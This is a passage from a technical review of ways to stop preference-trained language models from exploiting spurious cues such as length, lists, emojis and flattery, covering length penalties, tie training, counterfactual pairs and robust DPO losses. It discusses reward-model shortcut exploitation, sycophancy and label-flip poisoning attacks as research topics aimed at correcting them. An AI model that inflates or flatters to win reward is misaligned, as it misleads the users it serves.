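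Singhal and colleagues had already tried balancing the data by dropping pairs until the chosen response was longer than the rejected one as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, yet PPO with the new reward model produced 148-token answers that beat ordinary PPO's 257-token answers 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing can therefore help a lot if the pairs contain other signals that a model can learn, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore length.

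A correction can also go too far without hurting the benchmark score. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference pairs to teach models new facts, SamPO scored 57.3 on a reading test at the end of training, against 54.6 for DPO, but its answers had shrunk to two words. Answers that short may be enough for a factual quiz, but most users would want more from a chatbot.

### Whether other cues take over

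Each of these corrections requires someone to identify the cue first. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may not suit other kinds of exploitation. A policy may also rely more on another cue when its developers restrict its use of length.

In the log-linear theory, this depends on the type of correction. R-DPO keeps length in the prediction as a fixed term, so the policy's weights on other features stay at the annotators' values. If a correction instead prevents the policy from using length, the policy can put weight on lists as a proxy for length, even if annotators don't care about lists. A cue can serve as a proxy in the same way for a core feature that the policy represents poorly.

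This theory doesn't always hold for real models. Ferrara and colleagues measured how often the same models they had trained with length corrections used Markdown, adjusting the rates for length. With a moderate correction (α = 0.005), R-DPO used Markdown about as often as DPO did. With a strong one (α = 0.02), the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and its Markdown rate rose to 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for DPO and 58 per cent for the reference model.

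The signature experiment shows the same problem with two planted cues. Simulated annotators favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people. When the researchers corrected for both cues, BA-DPO removed 89 per cent of the shift that DPO had caused towards women's names. When they corrected only for gender, it removed 28 per cent, and the racial cue stayed almost as strong as under DPO. The policy had learned to favour the names of Black women, which satisfied the uncorrected racial preference and brought back much of the shift towards women's names.

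The clearest evidence that a length penalty can have side effects comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest value, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether an answer was right. Multiple-choice scores did not change.

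Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think it discouraged hedging, because hedging adds words and reward models may score it as a lack of confidence. A simpler possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the penalty removed words the model needed to work out its answer. Nobody has yet run the same test with the DPO corrections.

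Lamparth and colleagues also found a possible link between short answers and sycophancy. Among 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A preference for short answers could therefore favour agreement with the user, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

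Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can look identical on such a set whether it improves the trained policy, makes it worse or moves its preference to another cue. In one check, an existing correction for reward models cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models preferred shorter ones after the correction.

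A review of 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the model had switched to another cue. It recommends measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers of policies trained from at least two different reference models. Those measurements would still miss any other cue.

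## Adding ties and counterfactual pairs to the training data

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can change the training pairs so that a cue no longer predicts which response won. Discarding pairs until the cue is balanced can also remove much of the useful signal, as Singhal and colleagues found when they balanced length on WebGPT. A developer can keep that signal by retaining all the original pairs and adding new ones in which the cue does not predict the winner.

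### How a tie weakens a cue

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in spurious cues. For example, one response might list its points in bullets, while the other makes the same points in a paragraph. Moya and colleagues pick the winner of each tie at random and mix the ties with the ordinary training pairs, without changing the DPO loss.

The labels for tied pairs have to be random because a fixed rule would create a new bias. If the paragraph won every tie between a list and a paragraph, the policy would learn to avoid lists. With random labels, each format wins about half the ties, so format doesn't predict the winner.

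Contradictory labels can still teach the policy something. Suppose it gives the list a margin of *m* over the paragraph. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when *m* is 0. At a margin of 1, DPO's gradient weight is 0.731 if the label contradicts the policy and 0.269 if it agrees. The pushes towards the paragraph are therefore stronger than the pushes towards the list, and the margin shrinks until the policy is indifferent.

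The two responses in a tie have the same core features, so the weights on those features do not affect the margin. In the log-linear theory, ties add nothing to the average feature difference μ, and they add to the second-moment matrix Σ only in its spurious block. Ties therefore act like a penalty on large weights for the spurious cues only.

Moya and colleagues calculate how much the cues' weights shrink. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, $\lambda_0$ the second moment of each cue in those pairs, and σ² its second moment in the ties. If the cues are uncorrelated with one another, then in the linearised theory

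$$\frac{\lVert\tilde\theta_s\rVert \text{ with ties}}{\lVert\tilde\theta_s\rVert \text{ without ties}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

With 75 per cent ordinary pairs and a variance ratio σ²/λ₀ of 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.375. The ties therefore remove at least 62.5 per cent of the weight on the cues. For a cue that a response either has or lacks, a ratio of 5 means that it separates the two responses in every tie but in only a fifth of the ordinary pairs. At that ratio, the first few ties do the most:

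| Ties, as a share of the training data | Most that can remain of the cues' weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 17% |

Linear simulations with 8,000 training pairs matched this formula.

In the first row of the earlier two-feature example, annotators reward the cue slightly, and ordinary DPO gives the cue a weight of 0.27 and the core feature 0.67. If ties make up a quarter of the data, with σ² = 5, the cue's weight falls to 0.08 and the core feature's rises to 0.76. The core feature's weight rises because the correlated cue no longer substitutes for it. With no cue at all, the core feature's weight would be 0.8.

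In the last row of that example, where annotators ignore the cue, ties change neither of the final weights. But ties roughly halve the temporary weight that the cue gains early in training, from a peak of 0.15 to about 0.08. They could therefore help a developer who stops training early, even if the labels are sound.

Ties can also override annotators' preferences. Ferrara and colleagues showed that it is impossible to tell from votes alone whether long answers are better or annotators merely like them. A developer who adds a tie between a long answer and a short one has decided that length should not count.

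### Tests on a neural network and invented hotels

The simulated neural network described earlier is a demanding test for ties because its shortcut predicted quality so well. Moya and colleagues made ties a quarter of the training data, giving the two responses in each tie identical core features and opposite cues. With enough data, accuracy on pairs with reversed cues rose from about 25 to about 70 per cent, and accuracy on familiar pairs held up. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where sampling error was the larger problem.

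The network still used the cues to some extent. In a separate set of runs, the researchers compared its accuracy on pairs where the cues agreed with quality and on pairs where they conflicted with it. Adding ties to the training data narrowed the gap from about 70 to about 45 percentage points.

To test a language model, the researchers wrote prompts that each describe two invented hotels and ask which suits the user better. Price, distance, star rating and some amenities determine the right answer. Seven other details, such as the building's age, the lobby's size and the number of employees, don't affect the answer but correlate with it almost perfectly in the training data. The researchers used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with or without extra ties.

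The ties made up 30 per cent of the enlarged dataset. Each paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the most attractive value for all seven irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In low-contrast ties, the details followed the small difference in quality, so they were nearly the same for both hotels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Details track quality, as in training | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
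|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy on reversed details by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on familiar hotels. Low-contrast ties added just as many training pairs but helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. In another experiment, with five random seeds, accuracy rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10 per cent of the training data, about half of the 22.3-point gain when they made up 50 per cent.

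In the table, the model trained with high-contrast ties oddly did worse when the details were unrelated to quality than when they were reversed. If it still gave the attractive details positive weight overall, it should have done worst when they were reversed, and if that weight had become negative, it should have done worst on familiar hotels. The odd result may arise because all seven details moved together in these ties, which therefore penalised only the sum of the seven weights. The model could still have a positive weight on large lobbies and a negative one on new buildings. Such weights would cancel when the details move together in either direction, but would add noise when the details vary separately. If that is right, ties need to vary cues one at a time as well as all at once.

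### Choosing which ties to add

Every tie adds to the cost of training, and some ties teach the policy nothing. In their follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues work out which ones are worth adding. If *d* is the difference in cues between the two responses, the average gradient of a tie with respect to the spurious weights is

$$g = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

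When the margin is zero, the policy already treats the two responses as equal, so the gradient is zero and training on them changes nothing. As the margin grows, the gradient grows and then levels off.

The direction of the push also matters, because the ordinary pairs resist it and the core weights readjust. The influence of a tie is the reduction it causes in spurious energy *E*, the mean square of the cues' contribution to the margin:

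$$A = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d\,\big\rangle$$

Here *N* is the number of ordinary pairs, $\nabla_s E$ is the gradient of the energy with respect to the spurious weights, and $K_s$ is the curvature of the DPO loss along those weights once the core weights have readjusted. If the last factor has the opposite sign to the margin, adding the tie makes the policy rely more on cues. When the ties' total weight is small, their influences add up, so the best *k* ties are the ones with the largest influence.

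Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers propose ranking ties by the size of their margin, which needs only the usual four log-probabilities. They prove that a tie's expected influence is proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2) if the cue differences are normally distributed and vary in the same way as in ordinary pairs. Under these conditions, a tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5.

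In log-linear simulations, the influence formula correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower spurious energy 99.8 per cent of the time. The 100 ties with the largest margins worked as well as about 300 random ones.

The researchers then tested the rankings on two language tasks with the same small Llama model. In a new version of the hotel task, each response is the profile of a recommended hotel, and a tie pairs the winning profile with a copy that takes its seven irrelevant details from another hotel. In the other task, the chosen response to a risky question is always the safe one. The researchers scattered up to eight blue diamond emojis through each response, usually putting more in the safe one. A tie here pairs a safe response with the same text without diamonds.

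They trained a model on the ordinary pairs, used it to rank 2,000 ties, and then trained a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, cues reversed | 74.6 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Hotels, cues unrelated to quality | 85.7 | 92.9 | 95.8 |
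| Emojis, cues reversed | 59.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Emojis, cues unrelated to quality | 77.5 | 81.3 | 84.0 |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5 per cent with reversed cues and 73.4 per cent with unrelated ones. The test with unrelated cues matters because a model that had learned to penalise the cues would also do well when they were reversed. The ranking that needs less computation did about as well as the full influence calculation on hotels and better on emojis. Adding all the ties did not reduce accuracy on familiar hotels, but it did on familiar emoji pairs, from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent, because the model stopped relying on a cue that still worked there.

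The same approach helped a larger model, Qwen3 4B, in a single run. On hotels with reversed cues, 500 random ties raised its accuracy from 12.7 to 27.2 per cent, and 500 ties with large margins raised it to 62.6 per cent.

A developer might prefer to train a finished model a little longer on ties instead of starting again. This worked better than a fresh start with 100 ties but much worse with 2,000. Better accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a cue. After continued training on all the ties, accuracy on hotels with unrelated cues rose from 73.4 to 86.9 per cent, but the average squared margin between equally good profiles, which should fall towards zero, rose from 27.4 to 32.8. With a fresh start, that average fell to 0.5.

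Ranking by margin could do harm when the responses in a tie are not really equal. If one response is clearly better, a good policy prefers it by a large margin, so the pair ranks near the top. Training on that pair with a random label would then weaken the policy's preference for quality. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers built every tie by changing only irrelevant details.

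### Counterfactual pairs

Several related methods correct reward models rather than policies. RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, trains a reward model on neutral pairs. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt. Neither response answers the current prompt, so they can be labelled a tie without anyone listing the cues or editing any text. RRM uses soft labels for these pairs, since a label of one half gives the same average loss as picking a winner at random, with less noise.

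However, one off-topic response can be worse than another. A cake recipe and instructions for making a bomb are both useless as answers to a maths question, but a reward model shouldn't score them alike. Such pairs differ in core features, so training on them also changes the core weights, and the guarantee for tie training does not cover them.

Hyeonji Kim, Sujeong Oh and Sanghack Lee (2025) also use counterfactual pairs for reward models, but target only length. A counterfactual pair contains a response and a version of it edited to change one feature. Like RRM, their method keeps many added pairs after filtering, so training takes more compute.

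Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to diagnose reward models and then to correct them. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To test one feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to show more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

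Across the five features, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. People were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). The models disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of the pairs that tested formatting, because people liked lists too.

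Part of the bias was visible in the models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one response had one. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent, which can hardly explain so much disagreement by itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify small imbalances in the data.

To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one, keeping the original chosen response as the winner. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for formatting and from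 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy.

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the models' preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery weaker. With only 100 test pairs per feature, changes this small could also be chance. Overcorrection is still a risk, because the feature always appears in the losing response, and enough of these pairs would teach a reward model to penalise it. Ties do not have this problem, because their effect stops when the margin reaches zero. In the counterfactual pairs, the rewritten response also always loses, so the reward model could learn to penalise anything that reads like GPT-4o's rewriting.

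Edited responses can also serve as a test, without becoming training examples. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the chosen response of each pair to remove formatting, repetition or a confident tone, and measure how far the reward model's margin moves. They add a penalty if the edit makes the rejected response score higher. The total is the pair's sensitivity *s*, and the pair counts in the loss with weight

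$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

If an edit changes the margin by 0.4 without reversing the preference, the pair's weight is 0.6. The researchers recalculate the weights throughout training, because a pair may become a problem only once the reward model has learned the cue. When they calculated the scores only once, before training, the results were worse than with no weights.

On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where superficial cues are a poor guide, a reward model based on Qwen3 4B improved from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent, which is still only the level of guessing. Its overall score rose from 69.0 to 73.1. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent on the hard part. Training took about 12 per cent more computation.

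In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues also trained on the edited responses directly, adding each as an extra pair against the same rejected response. These runs scored 71.8 or 72.6 overall on RM-Bench, depending on how much the extra pairs counted. Both scores are better than ordinary training but worse than using the edits only to set weights. The runs did not test ties, because the edited response was always the preferred one in its pair.

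If a cue marks the winner in every pair, reweighting doesn't help, because lowering the weight of some pairs leaves the cue just as reliable in the rest. The developer then needs to add pairs that break the connection between the cue and winning, such as ties.

In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) train policies with DPO and apply a similar idea to cues in the prompt. They asked models to rate teaching from transcripts of American lessons that experts had scored, and added irrelevant facts such as the teacher's experience, education or demographic group. These facts moved ratings by up to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale. Larger models rated more accurately but were sometimes more sensitive to the added facts. Prompting and ordinary DPO did little to reduce this effect.

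Debiasing-DPO has the model reason about the same lesson twice, once from the plain request and once with the irrelevant fact added. DPO then trains the model towards the neutral reasoning and away from the biased reasoning, while a supervised term trains it to match the experts' scores. On average across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced bias by 84 per cent and improved accuracy by 52 per cent. The expert scores may account for much of the gain in accuracy, and most chatbot data have no comparable scores.

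Nam and Demszky only have to decide that a fact about the teacher should not affect the rating. Tie training requires the much harder judgement that two responses, such as a long answer and a short one, are equally good.

### Who decides that two responses are equal

In the hotel experiments, the researchers knew which hotels were equal because they had written the formula for quality. They could also delete emojis without changing a word of the answer. Neither paper on ties uses natural preference data, so there is no evidence yet that training on ties makes a general chatbot less wordy or less flattering. Testing this would require someone to confirm that the responses in each tie are equally good.

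Small random mistakes in that judgement do little harm. Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties in which the core features had a variance of 0.1 and the cues a variance of 5, and the cues still lost most of their weight. If ties make up a quarter of the data, mistakes of this size act like a penalty of only 0.033 on the core features, whose second moment is 1.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the longer answer in each supposed tie is slightly better because it contains a little more information. The policy can then treat the two responses as equal only if it penalises length enough to offset the weight it gives to better content. In the last row of the two-feature example, ordinary DPO ends up giving the cue no weight. Suppose a quarter of the data now consists of false ties, in which the response with more of the cue (a difference of 2) is also better on the core feature (a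 difference of 0.5). The cue's weight becomes −0.13, so the ties have introduced a bias against the cue.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers mainly when they contained more information. A developer who treats every long and short version of an answer as equal could therefore easily train the policy to leave out useful detail.

A developer could instead ask annotators to report ties, as Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed theirs to do. But these ties cannot remove the annotators' own bias. People who like long answers will call two responses equal when the longer one is slightly worse, because its length makes up for the difference. A policy that has learned their preferences gives this pair a margin of zero, so training on it doesn't change the policy. Reported ties can still weaken cues from other sources, such as the writing habits of the model that produced the winning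 responses.

AI judges have the same problem, and their biases can be larger than people's. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. If such a judge rated a flattering answer and a plain one as equal, the plain one would often be better.

The alternative is to make ties by editing a response. Nobody then has to judge which response is better overall, but the edit must change only style. This is easy for some cues, such as bold text and emojis, which a program can remove without changing any words. Removing the numbers from a list of instructions, however, may make them harder to follow.

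Longer rewrites are less reliable. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples of added wordiness, the original is a short sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also adds new facts, such as a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol, and it weakens the claim by saying that people "may" benefit. A reader could reasonably prefer either version for its content.

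Automatic checks catch only some of these changes. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues require an edited response to share at least 55 per cent of its tokens with the original. For maths, the threshold is 85 per cent, and the edit must also keep every number. Deleting "not" from a long answer would pass the 55 per cent check and could reverse the answer's meaning. One of their rules for programming answers removes unsupported claims about the code's efficiency, which many programmers would count as content. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may sometimes alter useful information.

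Style and content are even harder to separate for vagueness and sycophancy. Making an answer vaguer removes specific information. An answer that accepts a user's false claim can never tie with one that corrects it, because only the correction is true. A developer could label a correct answer and the same answer plus a compliment as a tie. This would train the policy to neither favour nor avoid compliments, but it might still abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it.

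## Robust objectives: wrong labels, worst-case distributions and confounders

Tie training requires someone to judge which responses are equally good. Robust losses avoid that judgement by keeping the training pairs as they are and changing how much they influence the policy. But they depend on other assumptions, which vary by method: that annotators occasionally pick the wrong response, that future users will differ from the annotators, or that a known bias or circumstance influenced the labels. These assumptions may not cover a spurious cue, because it can predict the winner even when every label is correct and the data are typical.

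### Labels flipped at random

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy preference labels at 20 to 40 per cent. The simplest model of this noise assumes every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, whatever the pair contains.

Label-smoothed DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

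$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

cDPO lowers the gradient weight from 1 − σ(*m*) to 1 − σ(*m*) − ε, where ε is the assumed flip rate. The weight reaches zero when σ(*m*) = 1 − ε, so a flip rate of 10 per cent gives a target margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Beyond that target, the gradient changes sign and shrinks the margin, so cDPO, like IPO, stops margins from growing without limit. At ε = ½ the loss is the same as for a tie.

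Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips instead of allowing for them. Their loss, rDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. The terms in log σ(−*m*) cancel, and the coefficient of −log σ(*m*) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1. The developer must know or guess ε. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, and report higher win rates than with DPO or cDPO.

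On pairs that appear only once, as most do, the correction makes a flexible policy's margins grow even faster than under DPO. Its gradient weight is DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never drops to zero. The added term is 0.125 when the flip rate ε is 10 per cent.

Neither loss removes a systematic cue. In the earlier two-feature example, where annotators slightly reward the cue, its mean is 0.3. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the feature difference, so random flips in 10 per cent of pairs shrink that mean to 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.24. They shrink the core feature's mean from 0.4 to 0.32 and leave the second moments unchanged. The linearised theory then gives these weights:

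| Loss and labels | Effective cue mean | Cue weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| DPO, 10% flipped | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| cDPO, 10% flipped | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| rDPO, 10% flipped | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The core weight is 2.5 times the cue weight in every row, so all four policies prefer the same responses. rDPO restores the mean to 0.3, so it recovers the clean labels but leaves the cue intact.

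In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested these losses on a planted length bias. They took the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest differences in length, labelled the longer response as the winner, and trained Llama 2 7B on a mixture of these and other pairs. With 30 per cent planted pairs, answers averaged 407 tokens after DPO, 366 after cDPO and 450 after rDPO. With 50 per cent, the averages were 418, 361 and 472. rDPO's correction for random flips made answers longer than plain DPO did, perhaps because of the extra gradient weight. cDPO's shorter answers are weak evidence that it resisted the cue, because it weakens everything the policy learns. Its win rate was also lower than DPO's.

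### Distrusting pairs that fit badly

A policy that has learned something about quality will tend to disagree with wrong labels. DPO responds to disagreement by giving the pair more weight. Liang and colleagues designed ROPO to do the opposite when the disagreement is large:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

The added term σ(−*m*) always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a badly fitted pair can raise it. The table compares the gradient weights, with ε = 0.1 for cDPO and rDPO and the ROPO paper's usual α = 14.

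| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

After each round of training, ROPO also drops the 20 per cent of pairs with the highest loss. To replace them, it samples new responses from the policy, labels each one as worse than the original responses, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss for each prompt.

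Liang and colleagues prove that random flips don't move the minimum of ROPO's added term as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Under DPO, flipping 20 per cent of the labels turns an 80 per cent preference into a 68 per cent one. But the added term is robust because it treats any majority as unanimous, which is dangerous when the majority favours a superficial cue. If the response with a list wins 55 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, DPO settles at a margin of 0.2. ROPO's full loss with α = 14 settles at 1.3, the margin DPO would reach if lists won 79 per cent of the time.

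Dropping badly fitted pairs can strengthen a spurious correlation. Suppose a policy has learned only to prefer longer responses, with a margin of 2, and the longer response won in 80 per cent of pairs. The loss is 0.13 on pairs where the longer response won and 2.13 on the rest. ROPO's filter would then remove the pairs where the shorter response won, and length would predict every remaining label. The Qwen3 pairs that Curci and colleagues generated are close to this case. ROPO's replacement pairs add another pattern, because the policy's own response always loses in them.

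The experiments could not reveal these problems, because they tested random flips only. Here are GPT-4's verdicts on Mistral 7B models trained on UltraFeedback, as win rates against an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
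| ROPO's loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With added label flips, ROPO's loss accounts for more of the gain here than its filter does, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part of their method. The filter does find wrong labels. In one run on Reddit summaries, 60 per cent of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34 per cent of the pairs with the highest DPO losses.

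Mistakes are also more likely on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair with a logistic regression that they train alongside the policy. Its inputs are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. The loss of their method, FA-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,(1-\sigma(m))\big]$$

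where $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated flip rate for the pair. If it exceeds one half, training pushes towards the response that the annotator rejected.

Because the inputs do not indicate which response is longer, FA-DPO can learn that annotators often err when lengths differ greatly, but not that they err in favour of the longer response. It may then strengthen the length bias. For example, if longer responses win 60 per cent of such pairs and the estimated flip rate is 20 per cent, the loss implies a true win rate of 67 per cent.

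Xu and colleagues report that, with 40 per cent of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 70.8 per cent of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO, against 51.9 per cent after DPO and 54.1 per cent after ROPO. However, they chose which labels to flip using a logistic rule on the same kind of features that FA-DPO uses, so the method already assumed the right form of rule. They did not test a cue that favours one response over the other.

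*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends against deliberate label flips by removing the pairs with the largest feature differences, where a flip would do the most damage. When an attack flipped the 30 per cent of labels with the most influence, the trained policy's KL divergence from a cleanly trained one was 0.018 with this defence and 0.155 without it. The paper's guarantee, which covers log-linear policies, limits the distance from what DPO would learn on clean labels, so it does not protect against a superficial cue in those labels.

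### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) assumes that the data a model meets in use may differ from its training data. It minimises the loss on the worst distribution *Q* within a distance ρ of the training distribution *P*:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

In effect, an adversary chooses *Q* after seeing the policy. If the policy relies on length, the adversary gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won, so relying less on length can limit the policy's losses.

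The protection this gives depends on what the adversary may change and by how much. Suppose a cue marks the winner in 80 per cent of pairs and the adversary can only reweight them. Making the cue useless requires a KL divergence of 0.22, and reversing it, so that it marks the winner in 20 per cent, requires 0.83. As with the DynaCF weights, no reweighting helps if the cue marks the winner in every pair.

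Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use KL reweighting in a method called Dr. DPO. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

with β′ = 1 by default. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, also reweight pairs within a KL limit. Their KLDPO weights pair *i*, with loss $\ell_i$, in proportion to

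$$w_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\tau)$$

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer pairs.

Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with low loss, while KLDPO gives more to pairs with high loss. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and with β′ and τ set to 1, Dr. DPO's weights are 1.42 and 0.58, and KLDPO's are 0.58 and 1.42. Dr. DPO's formula selects the distribution under which the labels are most probable, which is the best case for the policy, although Wu and colleagues describe it as the worst case. Favouring well-fitted pairs makes sense if the badly fitted ones have wrong labels. At the default setting, Dr. DPO's loss over a whole dataset has the same minimum as ROPO's added term, since minimising either one maximises the average of σ(*m*).

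When a policy has learned a cue, pairs where the cue fails have a high loss. Dr. DPO would discount these pairs and KLDPO would emphasise them. KLDPO is therefore the better candidate against a cue, but it also emphasises wrong labels, because the loss alone is not enough to tell a valuable counterexample from an annotator's mistake.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH with randomly flipped labels, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.1 per cent for rDPO and 55.2 per cent for DPO. Without added flips, the figures were 66.2, 64.4 and 63.6 per cent. Dr. DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose from 56.7 per cent without added flips to 61.7 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. Since wrong labels should not improve a model, this suggests the win rates are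 noisy or partly reflect something other than quality. Dr. DPO needs one extra line of code and almost no extra computation.

Xu and colleagues propose a second method, WDPO, which uses the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into another, so the adversary can alter the pairs themselves. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so they approximate it with a penalty:

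$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_z \ell(z)\rVert^2}$$

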